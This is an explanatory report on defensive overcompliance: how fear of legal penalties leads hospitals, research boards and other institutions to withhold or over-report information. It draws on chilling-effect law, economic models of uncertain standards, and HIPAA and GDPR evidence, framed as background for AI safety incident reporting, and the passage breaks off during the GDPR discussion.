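# Defensive overcompliance: how fear of liability affects what institutions disclose, and what this means for AI safety reporting

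## How fear of penalties changes what institutions disclose

Defensive overcompliance means doing more than a rule requires, or refusing to do what it permits, to lower one's own risk of punishment. A hospital overcomplies when it refuses to send a record to another hospital even though privacy law allows it. A bank overcomplies when it reports an ordinary transfer to the authorities because it could be fined for missing a suspicious one but not for reporting an innocent one. Organisations tend to overcomply when rules are vague, penalties are heavy, and they would themselves be penalised for mishandling the information they hold.

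Regulators care about this because they get much of their information about dangers inside companies from the companies themselves. This is now true of AI regulators too, because California's SB 53 and similar state laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents, which each law defines. Health care, banking and aviation have had disclosure rules for much longer and provide most of the evidence on how organisations respond to them.

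### Overcompliance, chilling and ordinary burden

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful conduct because they fear a penalty aimed at other conduct. The phrase comes from American free-speech law. Paul Freund used it in a 1951 law review article, and the US Supreme Court made it prominent over the next two decades. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan considered a libel rule that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or risk almost unlimited damages. Brennan reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even true statements, because they might fail to prove them in court or be unable to afford to try.

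Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the idea of a chilling effect the form that lawyers still use. He calls deterrence "benign" when a law stops the conduct it targets, and chilling "invidious" when the same law also stops conduct that it protects. Invidious chilling happens because courts can make mistakes. A person who knows that an act is lawful can still fear that a court will decide otherwise, and a rational person takes that possibility into account. The feared punishment may be a fine, prison, civil liability or the loss of a government benefit, and even a successful defence costs money. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, sets out this argument and then criticises it.

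Overcompliance is a broader term than chilling, which usually means abstaining from something. An overcomplying institution may also do a great deal that no rule requires, such as filing extra reports.

Overcompliance differs from a burden that the law imposes. If a statute forbids a hospital to release a record without the patient's signature, and the hospital waits two weeks for one, it is complying with the law, even if the delay is harmful and the statute foolish. If the statute lets the hospital release the record for treatment without a signature, and the hospital waits anyway, the hospital is responsible for the delay. People inside the hospital may describe both cases in the same words ("we can't, because of privacy law"), which is one reason the subject is confusing. The two cases need very different remedies. A legislature can remove a legal burden by amending the statute, but an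 amendment won't help a hospital that has misread the statute, or one that reads it correctly but doesn't trust the regulator to do so.

Penney's main objection to Schauer is empirical. Schauer assumes that people know roughly what the law is and weigh the consequences of breaking it. Decades of research on deterrence suggest that people often do neither, and one review that Penney cites found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". Penney proposes that people who are unsure what to do mostly conform to what they take to be the social norm. Most of the research behind this concerns individuals, and much of it is about crime. The objection has less force against institutions such as hospitals and banks, which employ staff to know the rules and estimate the risk. It still has some force, because a compliance officer who cannot tell what a vague rule requires may well copy a nearby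 hospital, and the cautious practice can continue after the fear that prompted it has passed.

### Four ways information is lost

Fear of penalties most obviously affects disclosure when an institution refuses to share a record, a dataset or an account of an accident that the law would allow it to share. Researchers can at least count these refusals, because the people who asked know they were turned down.

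An institution can also avoid learning about a hazard. A company that never tests its product for a certain defect has no result to disclose, and no document that a plaintiff could later show a jury. Companies have the most reason to do this where the law punishes failing to act on a known hazard more harshly than it punishes ignorance. Steven Shavell has modelled when liability encourages firms to learn about risk and when it discourages them. Avoiding the test is worse than refusing to disclose a known defect, because the company cannot fix a defect it has not found.

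In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, but communications made to obtain legal advice are generally exempt. A company that expects to be sued therefore has reason to let its lawyers commission the investigation of an accident and receive the findings. The company may learn what went wrong, but engineers elsewhere in the firm may never read the analysis, and other companies running the same equipment almost certainly will not. Lawyers also edit reports, and can reduce a frank account of causes to a list of facts that commit the company to nothing.

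Finally, institutions can file defensively, which means reporting events of little value because they are punished for failing to report but not for reporting too much. Even when each report is accurate, the regulator ends up knowing less, because its staff must search thousands of trivial reports for the few that matter. Előd Takáts has modelled this for banks.

The same fear of penalties can therefore lead institutions to withhold information in one industry and report too much in another, depending on which mistake the law punishes. A cautious institution will tend to withhold information covered by a privacy rule but report it when the law imposes a reporting duty.

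### Craswell and Calfee's model of uncertain standards

Richard Craswell and John Calfee dropped the assumption, once common among economists, that everybody knows what a legal rule requires. They did so first in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and then in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper, gives the derivations. Craswell and Calfee measure how risky an activity is; this section measures care instead, which reverses the signs but does not change the results.

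An institution chooses a level of care, x. Care costs c(x), which rises with x. The law demands something like "reasonable" care, and the institution will learn what that meant only when a court or regulator judges it afterwards. So it faces a chance of liability, p(x), which falls as care rises but may never reach zero. If it is liable it pays a penalty D. The institution picks x to minimise

c(x) + p(x)D.

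At the best choice, the last unit of care costs exactly as much as it saves in expected penalties:

c′(x) = −p′(x)D.

An institution's incentive to take more care is the penalty, D, multiplied by p′, the rate at which extra care changes the odds of liability. An institution with a fixed 30% chance of liability therefore has no reason to spend more on care, while one that could cut its chance from 2% to 1% would pay up to a hundredth of D to do it.

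Whether the result is too much care depends on what care is worth to everyone else. Let h(x) be the expected harm to others. The socially best level, x*, is the point where another unit of care costs as much as the harm it prevents, so c′(x*) = −h′(x*). Setting this beside the institution's own condition gives the test. At x*, the institution will want to go further if

−p′(x*)D > −h′(x*),

that is, if one more unit of care reduces its expected penalty by more than it reduces real harm. If the inequality runs the other way, the institution stops short. The fixed penalty that gets care exactly right is D* = h′(x*)/p′(x*), the marginal harm divided by the marginal change in the odds.

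That formula contradicted the standard advice since Jeremy Bentham, which was to raise penalties to make up for offenders who escape. If one in ten is caught, the penalty should be ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell showed that with a fixed fine this works only where the choice is all or nothing, as with murder. Where people can be more or less careful, multiplying the fine can push them well past the point where extra care is worth its cost.

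Many penalties grow with the harm done. If a liable institution pays for all the harm, D becomes h(x), and the effect of one more unit of care on the institution's total costs, measured at x*, is

−(1 − p)h′ + p′h.

Harm and the chance of liability both fall as care rises, so the first term is positive and the second is negative. The first term represents the incentive to take too little care. The institution escapes liability with probability 1 − p, so it does not get the full benefit of the harm it prevents. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, gives the example of a driver for whom slowing down costs $4 and prevents $6 of expected harm. Slowing down is worthwhile for society, but if courts would hold the driver liable only half the time, it saves the driver just $3, so the driver does not slow down. The second term represents the incentive to take too much care. Each extra precaution raises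 the chance of paying nothing, which is valuable when damages cover the whole harm.

Whether institutions take too much or too little care depends a good deal on how uncertain the standard is. If the possible standards form a bell curve around x*, one more unit of care at x* lowers the chance of liability by about 0.4 divided by the curve's standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation halves the reduction. A small safety margin is enough when the rule is nearly clear, but the institution needs a larger and more expensive one as the rule gets vaguer. When the rule is so vague that no affordable amount of care makes much difference to the verdict, the institution takes less care than it should. Schwartz judges that the tendency towards too much care generally dominates unless views of the proper standard vary very widely.

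The size of the penalty for narrowly missing the standard matters just as much. Schwartz recounts an objection by the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, who assume that a careless party pays only for the harm its carelessness caused. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. The best height is ten feet, but a court mistakenly demands eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence would owe damages only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since higher ones would have cleared the taller fence too. Those damages come to less than the cost of the extra foot, so the owner builds to ten feet and the court's mistake does no harm. Calfee and Craswell also find that if the penalty starts at zero and rises with the size of the breach, uncertainty can produce too little care but never too much. Overcompliance arises only when the penalty for a slight breach is nearly as large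 as the penalty for a serious one, as with a large fixed fine for any violation.

Calfee and Craswell work through a case in which courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Overcompliance is still the usual outcome, except where the best level of risk is very close to zero. They also find that risk aversion increases overcompliance.

Vague law hurts firms even when it barely changes what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that an uncertain firm may adjust its effort only slightly, up or down, yet face a greater chance that the regulator will disapprove. In a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they link this harm to targeted enforcement, in which regulators are more likely to pursue worse violations. This explains why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept stricter ones to get them. It also makes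 a company's complaint about vague law poor evidence of overcompliance.

There is also a case for vague standards. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, observe that taking care costs some organisations more than others, while the law often sets a single standard for all. If the standard is perfectly clear, many organisations take exactly the care it requires, including some that could do more at little cost. A vaguer standard removes the sharp drop in liability at that level, so organisations with low costs take more care than those with high costs. A legislature that removes all doubt from a rule may therefore reduce useful effort as well as wasted effort.

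### One record and two penalties

Many disclosure decisions have only two options. A hospital, for example, either sends a record or withholds it, and decides by comparing the total consequences of each.

In a hypothetical case, sharing a record saves a hospital $2,000, perhaps by avoiding a repeat test. The hospital's lawyers estimate a 2% chance that sharing will lead to a $250,000 privacy penalty. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $250,000 = $5,000, so sharing loses $3,000 on average. Withholding costs nothing, so the hospital withholds the record. If the legislature then adds a $100,000 penalty for withholding, and the hospital has a 5% chance of having to pay it, withholding has an expected cost of $5,000. That is more than the $3,000 expected loss from sharing, so sharing becomes the less expensive choice.

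| Rules in force | Expected result of sharing | Expected result of withholding | Hospital's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrongful sharing only | $2,000 − $5,000 = −$3,000 | $0 | Withhold |
| Penalties for wrongful sharing and for withholding | $2,000 − $5,000 = −$3,000 | −$5,000 | Share |

The new penalty makes the hospital share but doesn't ease its fear. The hospital still expects to lose $3,000 on every such record and would be better off never having held it. Clearer rules could have led it to share at less cost. Under the original rules, it would have shared if the chance of a privacy penalty had been under 0.8% or the penalty under $100,000. If the true chance was already 0.1% and the lawyers had overestimated it, a credible statement from the regulator would have been enough.

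A second penalty also makes legal review more valuable. Suppose a review would cut the chance of a privacy penalty from 2% to 0.5%. Under the original rules, the hospital would pay at most $750 for it, because above that price refusing the request would be the better choice. With the second penalty, it would pay up to $3,750.

The second penalty leads the hospital to make doubtful disclosures as well as safe ones. It now shares any record for which it puts the chance of a privacy penalty below 2.8%, including some it should withhold. Kaplow (2012) describes the same trade-off in general terms in *Burden of Proof*, where the evidence a legal system requires before imposing liability affects both how much harm it deters and how much good conduct it discourages. Schwartz adds that, for yes-or-no choices, mistakes in either direction weaken the incentive to obey the law, because that incentive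 depends on how much better people expect to fare by obeying than by disobeying. A hospital that thinks lawful and unlawful sharing are fined about equally often gains nothing by telling them apart.

### What would count as evidence

The theory is far more developed than the evidence. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that there was no evidence of how often courts make such errors or how the errors affect behaviour. Nearly twenty years later, Davis (2017), in *The Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, found virtually no empirical work on the causes and consequences of legal uncertainty, perhaps because nobody had a practical way to measure it.

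*Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds that the Supreme Court has never set a test for proving a chilling effect. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, six justices struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the donor lists they already filed with the federal government. The risk of scaring off donors was enough for them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, wanted proof that the rule actually burdened someone. A court protecting a constitutional right may have good reason to act on a risk, but a claim that fear of liability changed what an institution disclosed needs proof closer to what Sotomayor wanted.

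Identifying defensive overcompliance requires a legal baseline, meaning what the law permitted or required for the kind of information in question at the time. Without one, a refusal to disclose could simply be obedience to the law. The baseline should come from the statute, the regulations and the regulator's guidance, not from the institution's account of its duties, because that account is what is being tested. Where the law is unsettled, one can say at most that the institution chose the cautious end of the range of plausible interpretations.

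The next step is to compare the same institutions before and after a rule changed, or institutions that face the rule with similar ones that do not. Penney used a before-and-after comparison to study Wikipedia, tracking monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. The first reports of Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance appeared in June 2013, and average monthly views fell by 19.5% after that month. Articles on security, on infrastructure and on the site's most popular subjects showed no statistically significant drop in June 2013. The popular articles are a weak control because their traffic varied so much that a large change could have gone undetected. Traffic to the other two groups was steadier, which makes a general decline in readership unlikely.

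But reading Wikipedia is legal, and Penney found no reports of anyone being arrested for it. Penney concludes that readers feared for their privacy and that fear of legal punishment cannot explain the drop. A good comparison can show that behaviour changed without showing why.

Apart from fear of penalties, institutions' usual motives for withholding information are commercial secrecy, cost and convenience. A company may keep an accident quiet because the details would help a competitor or frighten customers. A hospital's records office may be short of staff, or its software may be unable to send the file. Blaming the law is comfortable in any of these situations, so surveys of why institutions withheld something deserve less weight than records of what they did.

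The reasons for refusing to disclose information can be distinguished because they respond to different changes. If institutions refuse because they fear liability, they should refuse less often when a legislature grants immunity and changes nothing else, and their refusals should be concentrated on information that could support a lawsuit. A company protecting trade secrets would keep refusing after immunity was granted, and would refuse most often when the information had commercial value. If the cause is cost or bad software, more money and better software should solve the problem without a change in the law.

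This kind of test works best for refusals, because researchers can count them. For defensive filing, a rise in the number of reports shows little until someone checks how many the authorities found useful. Avoided knowledge is the hardest to study, because a test that an institution never ran leaves no record. About the best a researcher can do is compare how often similar companies look for problems with and without legal protection for what they find.

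## Hospitals and the HIPAA Privacy Rule

US health privacy law is a good place to look for defensive overcompliance because its requirements are public and, for most everyday disclosures, fairly clear. Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, mainly to help people keep their insurance and to standardise electronic claims. It also gave itself three years to pass a privacy law but missed the deadline, so the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule instead. Most hospitals, doctors and insurers have had to follow the rule since April 2003.

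### What the rule permits

The Privacy Rule forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to use or disclose identifiable health information unless one of its provisions allows it, but those provisions are broad. A hospital may send records to another doctor for treatment without asking the patient. It may give information to public health authorities that have legal power to collect it, and it may make any report that another law requires. A doctor may talk to a patient's family if the patient agrees, or if the doctor infers, using "professional judgment", that the patient doesn't object. When a patient is unconscious, the doctor decides whether telling the family would be in the patient's best interests.

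For purposes such as billing, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to share only the "minimum necessary" information. This vague standard doesn't apply to treatment, so a family doctor can send a specialist the whole chart. Psychotherapy notes have extra protection. Some states also have stricter laws on mental health, genetic or addiction records, so a refusal that would be overcautious in one state may be legally required in another.

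The rules are tighter for research. A researcher generally needs each patient's signed authorisation, unless a review board (a committee that approves research on people) waives it. The board may do so if the privacy risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

*Privacy or Safety?* (Halamka and McGraw, 2015) discusses a hospital that went further than HIPAA required. To protect privacy, it allowed only patients' initials on the paper lists that doctors handed over between shifts. Two patients on one unit had the same initials and both had severe cognitive impairment, and the overnight doctor ordered a brain scan for the wrong one. The day team caught the mistake in time.

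Halamka and McGraw also note that HHS can fine a hospital for violating the rule, but no one can fine it for over-interpreting the rule. *Preserving Clinician Discretion Under Health Privacy Regulation*, by Charles and Lori Kels in The Regulatory Review, traces this imbalance to the rule's design. The rule requires disclosure only to patients (or their representatives) and to HHS. Every other disclosure is optional, so for years a hospital that refused another hospital's request broke no federal rule.

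### The penalties and how HHS uses them

Congress first capped civil penalties at $100 per violation, and at $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. In 2009 it raised the penalties and introduced four tiers based on blame. The lowest tier is for organisations that did not know about a violation and could not reasonably have known, and the highest is for wilful neglect that was not corrected.

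The official annual cap for 2026 is $2,190,294, according to Accountable's *Recent HIPAA Violation Cases* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. But in 2019 HHS announced that it would apply caps of $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000 to the three less serious tiers. HHS also cannot fine an organisation for a violation corrected within 30 days of when the organisation knew or should have known about it, unless the violation involved wilful neglect. A compliance officer who knows only the official cap will greatly overestimate the likely cost of an honest mistake.

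Fines are also rare for a country with thousands of hospitals. Neolytix, which sells services to medical practices, counts 16 HIPAA enforcement actions in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Halamka and McGraw report that large penalties generally go to organisations with a pattern of violations, while HHS tends to respond to an isolated, inadvertent mistake by explaining the rule. The first civil fine HHS imposed under the Privacy Rule was $4.3 million, against Cignet Health in 2011, for refusing to give patients their own records and then failing to cooperate with investigators.

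Hospitals have reasons besides HIPAA fines to be careful. Patients can sue under state law, though not under HIPAA itself, and a publicised leak may drive patients away. Even so, a hospital that withholds a record from a treating doctor for fear of a HIPAA fine is guarding against a very unlikely penalty.

### Consent and recruitment in medical research

Much of the early evidence comes from medical researchers, who quickly noticed that they were losing data. *Potential impact of the HIPAA privacy rule on data collection* (Armstrong et al., 2005) compared two groups of patients in a University of Michigan registry of heart attacks and related emergencies. Before the rule, staff telephoned patients after six months and asked for spoken consent to an interview. After the rule took effect, they mailed patients a form asking for written permission to call. Consent fell from 96.4% of 1,221 patients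 to 34.0% of 967. The patients who returned the form were older, more often married and less likely to have died within six months, so a study based only on them would have underestimated the death rate.

This effect comes mostly from the rule itself, which generally requires written authorisation for research. The comparison probably overstates the effect, though, because the registry also switched from phone calls to letters when it began requiring a signature, and people who would answer a call may never return a form.

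A randomised trial at the Mayo Clinic gives a better estimate of the effect of the form alone. Beebe and colleagues asked 6,939 people to take part in a study, randomly assigning them to be asked with or without a HIPAA authorisation form. About 55% took part without the form and about 40% with it, and the researchers found no detectable bias in who dropped out. The National Academies' *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, part of a 2009 Institute of Medicine review, includes the trial.

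The Mayo form was one page long, but most institutions used longer ones and seem to have created some of the problem themselves. Breese and colleagues examined templates from 125 leading academic medical centres and 31 independent review boards. The authorisation added an average of 744 words to the consent form. By one measure, the median template required a first-year college reading level, although the rule requires plain language. Breese and colleagues believed that many institutions saw the form more as protection against liability than as a way to inform patients.

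The best evidence on how institutions interpret the Privacy Rule comes from a study of pregnancy complications at the University of Pittsburgh. The epidemiologist Roberta Ness recorded how many women joined the study each week as the institution changed its policy.

| Period | Institution's policy | Women recruited per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | Before the rule | 12.4 |
| 2002 | Four-month halt while it decided how to apply the rule | 0 |
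| April–September 2003 | No waivers of authorisation | 2.5 |
| October 2003–May 2004 | Waivers allowed, with the patient's own doctor's consent | 5.7 |
| June 2004 | Waivers withdrawn after a merger | 3.3 |

The halt came before anybody had to comply with the rule. From April 2003 the rule stayed the same while recruitment more than doubled and then fell again, so the institution's choices must explain much of the change. The last figure covers a single month, and there was no comparison hospital. The table shows that the rule did not force the institution to refuse waivers, but it doesn't prove that refusing them was wrong, since the rule leaves them to the board's judgment.

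### Review boards and hospitals that refused

Ness (2007) surveyed 1,527 epidemiologists through 13 professional societies for *Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*. About two-thirds said the rule had made research considerably harder, and about a quarter said it had greatly improved patients' confidentiality. These are opinions, and people with grievances are more likely to answer such a survey.

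Ness also described five hypothetical studies that a review board should have approved under the rule, either outright or with a waiver. Depending on the study, between 4.7% and 33.8% of the epidemiologists expected their own board to refuse. If they were right, those boards were overcomplying, but Ness did not observe any board decisions. MDedge, a medical news service, reported Ness's finding that 11% had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected a refusal, so no board has a record of refusing those studies.

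Lydon-Rochelle and Holt asked 19 hospitals near the University of Washington for records for a study of birth data. The university's review board had already approved the project, and the rule lets hospitals rely on one board's approval, but none of the 19 did. Nine overcomplied by insisting on a full review of their own, and they gave the rule's civil and criminal penalties as the main reason. Civil penalties were still $100 per violation at the time.

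Newgard and colleagues sent 27 hospitals in Los Angeles County the same proposal for an observational study of children hurt in car crashes. The study clearly qualified for a waiver, but six hospitals refused to take part, and the median approval time at the others was 118 days. Before the Privacy Rule, all 27 hospitals had approved a much riskier project, a randomised trial of emergency airway treatment in children. Newgard and colleagues largely blamed the rule for the difference but acknowledged that they could not prove this. The comparison is rough because the two studies were dissimilar and took place some years apart.

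After the Privacy Rule took effect, 17 hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area restricted the California Cancer Registry's access to patient data, even though state law required them to report cancer cases and the rule permitted it. The dispute lasted two years and nearly ended a study of why Black residents had higher rates of lung cancer. The Institute of Medicine blamed the hospitals' overly conservative reading of the rule.

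In one international trial of a treatment for brain injury, US sites left out some data that the Privacy Rule allowed and some that it restricted. Every European site recorded patients' ages, but only 5 of the 15 US sites did. The rule allows the age of anyone under 90 even in de-identified data, so most of those omissions were unnecessary. Five US sites also left out the date and time of injury. Dates do count as identifiers, so these sites had a reason to omit them, though they could have shared them under a data-use agreement. Stripping identifiers loses useful information even when everyone reads the rule correctly. Clause and colleagues found that it removed 31% of the data elements from a set of hospital discharge records, including the time between episodes of care.

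The Institute of Medicine concluded that over-interpretation of the Privacy Rule was common and that differences between institutions were harming research. How much of this came from fear is less clear. AcademyHealth, a professional society, surveyed 396 lead researchers, and 16% said fear of penalties had stopped organisations from giving them data. Another 10% said organisations had given up research because of privacy concerns. But 43% said penalties had no effect or had not stopped them getting data, and nearly 30% didn't know.

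### HIPAA as an excuse

Hospitals may have already been reluctant to share records, and HIPAA may have given them an acceptable excuse to refuse, whether or not they feared liability. Patients' requests for their own records are a useful test because the rule requires disclosure. Refusing these requests gives a hospital no legal protection, so fear of a privacy penalty is a poor explanation for obstruction.

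In 2017, Harlan Krumholz's group at Yale tested how 83 top-ranked hospitals handled patients' requests for their records (Lye, Forman and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of US Hospital Compliance With Regulations for Patients' Requests*). The researchers collected each hospital's request form, then called its records department, posing as a patient and following a script. All 83 hospitals said on the phone that they could release the entire record, but only 44 offered that option on the form. Quoted fees for a 200-page record ran as high as $541.50. Of the 82 hospitals that quoted a fee, 48 asked for more than the $6.50 flat fee that HHS recommended for records kept electronically. At least six hospitals gave processing times longer than their state allowed.

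This is mostly undercompliance. High fees and incomplete forms don't protect a hospital from privacy fines, and poor administration or the wish to recover costs explains them better. The study's $6.50 benchmark is loose because the callers asked for posted paper copies. The callers also spoke to only one person at each hospital. When the researchers followed up on the six slow hospitals, including Yale's own, they learned that official policy at four differed from what the caller had been told. Some patients at those hospitals would have dealt with an employee who didn't know the rules.

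The sceptic's explanation is also plausible for exchanges of records between competitors. Wilkes (2015), in *The Creation of HIPAA Culture*, blames vague standards and fear of penalties for providers' reluctance to join health information exchanges, the networks they use to share patient records. Wilkes had worked for the Houston exchange and cites an $11.5 million HHS-funded study that found many organisations had adopted privacy practices with "no basis in law". But joining an exchange costs money and makes it easier for patients to move to a rival hospital. A hospital worried about either could use unfounded privacy practices as a reason not to join.

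Commercial motives explain much less of what the Bay Area hospitals and the nine review boards in Washington state did. A cancer registry doesn't compete for patients, and a hospital earns nothing by reviewing a study twice. Inconvenience could still be a reason, and a board that wants to keep control over research may cite penalties as its excuse. The evidence for fear is therefore strongest when the request came from researchers or public bodies, and weakest when the hospital could charge for the record or lose business by sharing it.

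### How compliance staff read the rules

Hospitals may also refuse because their own experts misunderstand the law. In a 2025 study in *The Permanente Journal*, researchers gave 16 compliance professionals five clinical scenarios based on the American Medical Association's "Debunking Regulatory Myths" series. One involved sending a patient's information to a specialist, which HIPAA allows without consent unless the information includes psychotherapy notes. The others concerned matters such as drinks at workstations and who may enter a doctor's orders. FPM's *Misinterpreted regulations create unnecessary work for physicians and their teams* (2025) reports that the answers varied widely and that some participants saw violations where there were none.

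The study shows how overcompliance can start, but it did not observe any hospital's conduct. Its sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common such errors are, and only one scenario was about HIPAA. A co-author was a vice-president of the American Medical Association, which campaigns to reduce doctors' paperwork. *Yes, doctors and compliance officers can work together* (Henry, 2025) describes a separate study, which found that health care managers had full power to change 78% of the rules that doctors and patients considered obstructive. Hospitals could evidently drop many of these rules without waiting for Congress, whatever their reason for adopting them.

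Privacy officers also decide when to report a leak. If someone may have seen patient information improperly, the organisation must notify the patients and HHS unless a four-part risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. Failing to make a required report is a violation, but reporting can lead to an investigation, so fear could lead an officer to report too often or too rarely.

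*To Report or Not Report Health Care Data Breaches* (2020) describes how 123 privacy officers said they would handle three hypothetical incidents. When they had very little information about the incident, 39% would report it. If a burglar had access to 450 paper records but took none, 73.2% would report, and 91.9% would report a ransomware attack that may have exposed 750 unencrypted records.

Officers with a specialist privacy credential were less likely to report the vague incident (12.7% versus 42.7%, after adjusting for other differences). In the burglary case, those with graduate education were less likely to report than those with a high school diploma or associate's degree (56.2% versus 98.2%). Less expert officers may report defensively, while experts recognize when they don't have to report, but it is equally possible that experts are better at finding reasons not to. The researchers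 deliberately made the incidents ambiguous and did not ask officers for their reasons, so the survey shows that officers disagreed over a vague reporting threshold but cannot establish overcompliance.

### Penalties for withholding

HHS first tried to correct hospitals' misreadings by publishing plain-English guidance, and in 2016 Congress told it to produce more guidance and model training. The Institute of Medicine had also recommended legal protection for review board members who decide in good faith, because patients had begun to name individual members in lawsuits. Charles and Lori Kels prefer guidance to punishing overprotective hospitals because it is cheap and leaves doctors free to use their judgment. However, Halamka and McGraw described a hospital that still got the rule wrong 12 years after it took effect, even though they thought HHS's guidance on treatment "could not be clearer".

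In 2019 HHS began to punish withholding more systematically through its Right of Access Initiative, which targets organisations that fail to give patients their records on time. Concentra agreed to pay $112,500 after a patient had to ask for records six times, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Health Company Pays $112,500 to Settle HIPAA Right to Access Enforcement Action*. That settlement, in December 2025, was the initiative's 54th action. The 55th came in late August 2026, when an eye-care company paid $50,000, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000* (2026). This penalty was HHS's ninth under HIPAA that year and the first that year under the initiative.

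In November 2026 HHS also tightened the duty to give patients access to their records. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the new rule cuts the deadline from 30 days to 15, requires free transfers to personal health apps, and makes providers post their fees online. Lye and colleagues found that 43% of hospitals mentioned no fees on their forms or the accompanying web pages. These changes don't help researchers or other hospitals, because the right of access belongs to the patient.

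The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires them or an exception applies. A hospital can therefore be penalized for refusing a disclosure that HIPAA permits but does not require. Software developers and health information exchanges face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Information Blocking*, a page from the HHS inspector general. Hospitals and doctors face reductions in Medicare payments.

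The law also sets different standards of knowledge for these groups. Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* explains that a developer or exchange is liable if it knew or should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with access, while a health care provider is liable only if it knew that the practice was unreasonable. A hospital that sincerely but wrongly believes HIPAA forbids a disclosure may therefore avoid liability. This makes the law better suited to punishing deliberate obstruction than to correcting honest overcaution, although a hospital will find it harder to claim it did not know the rule each time HHS explains it.

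Enforcement has been slow. The inspector general's penalty rule took effect in September 2023, and HHS finalised the Medicare reductions in 2024. *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman and Franco, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026 and no enforcement since 2021. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a more active approach in September 2025. The office that certifies medical record software (ONC) has since started issuing formal notices to developers accused of information blocking, which Healthcare Dive called the first potential enforcement action since Congress banned the practice. Developers that lose certification could lose customers, so they may worry more about that than about a fine.

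*Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer companies may be obstructing the flow of records, though some could be doing so frequently. That pattern fits commercial obstruction by a few companies better than general confusion about privacy law. The finding relies on exchanges' own reports, however, and better software could have produced the same decline. Nobody had faced enforcement by February 2026, so any deterrent effect before then must have come from the threat alone. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 HHS put off a decision on its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules.

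## Research data and domain records under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, applies more broadly than HIPAA, which binds health care organisations and their contractors. The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles information about people in Europe, and its fines can be much larger. Under the GDPR, research institutes withheld data from colleagues abroad, internet companies hid records that the law did not protect, and other organisations phoned the regulator about breaches too minor to require reporting.

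### What the GDPR protects and punishes

US law generally lets an organisation use personal data unless a rule forbids it. Dove (2018) explains in *The EU General Data Protection Regulation* that European law presumes the opposite, so an organisation needs a lawful basis for everything it does with such data. There are six possible bases, including consent and a task in the public interest.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information about a company as such doesn't count. Medical researchers mostly work with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each patient's name and someone keeps the key separately. Regulators have treated this as personal data because someone with the key can identify the patients. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but a data set detailed enough to be useful can often identify people, as a genome always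 can.

The GDPR makes allowances for research. Using health data requires an extra justification, which scientific research can supply where EU or national law provides for it. The law also presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose of collection. But Molnár-Gábor, Beauvais and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bridging the European Data Sharing Divide in Genomic Science* that the rules on sending data abroad give research no such preference.

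Data can flow freely to a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if the European Commission has declared that country's protection adequate. Otherwise the sender needs a safeguard, usually standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafts and the parties may not alter. Exceptions exist, such as explicit consent to the transfer, but regulators read them narrowly and don't accept them for routine use.

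In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for participating US companies, because of American surveillance. The court upheld the standard clauses but required senders to check whether the law of the receiving country would let the recipient comply with them. By then the Commission had twice got this assessment wrong for the United States. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues doubt that a research group can do better, and they found no helpful guidance on making the assessment.

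An organisation that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to report a data breach is half that. The GDPR sets no fine for refusing a lawful transfer or for reporting a harmless breach. Each country decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies at all, so the 4% figure overstates the risk for many hospitals and research institutes.

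### Health data for researchers outside Europe

*International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), by the European academy networks ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, reports that the GDPR had stalled at least 40 cancer-risk studies at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). That count comes from the NIH, which wanted the rules changed.

The academies' summary gives a much larger number, saying that the GDPR affected more than 5,000 collaborative projects in 2019. Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* (2021) repeated this claim. In the body of the academies' report, however, about 5,000 is the number of projects then under way between the NIH and European countries. The proportion that involved sharing data was unknown, though "probably high".

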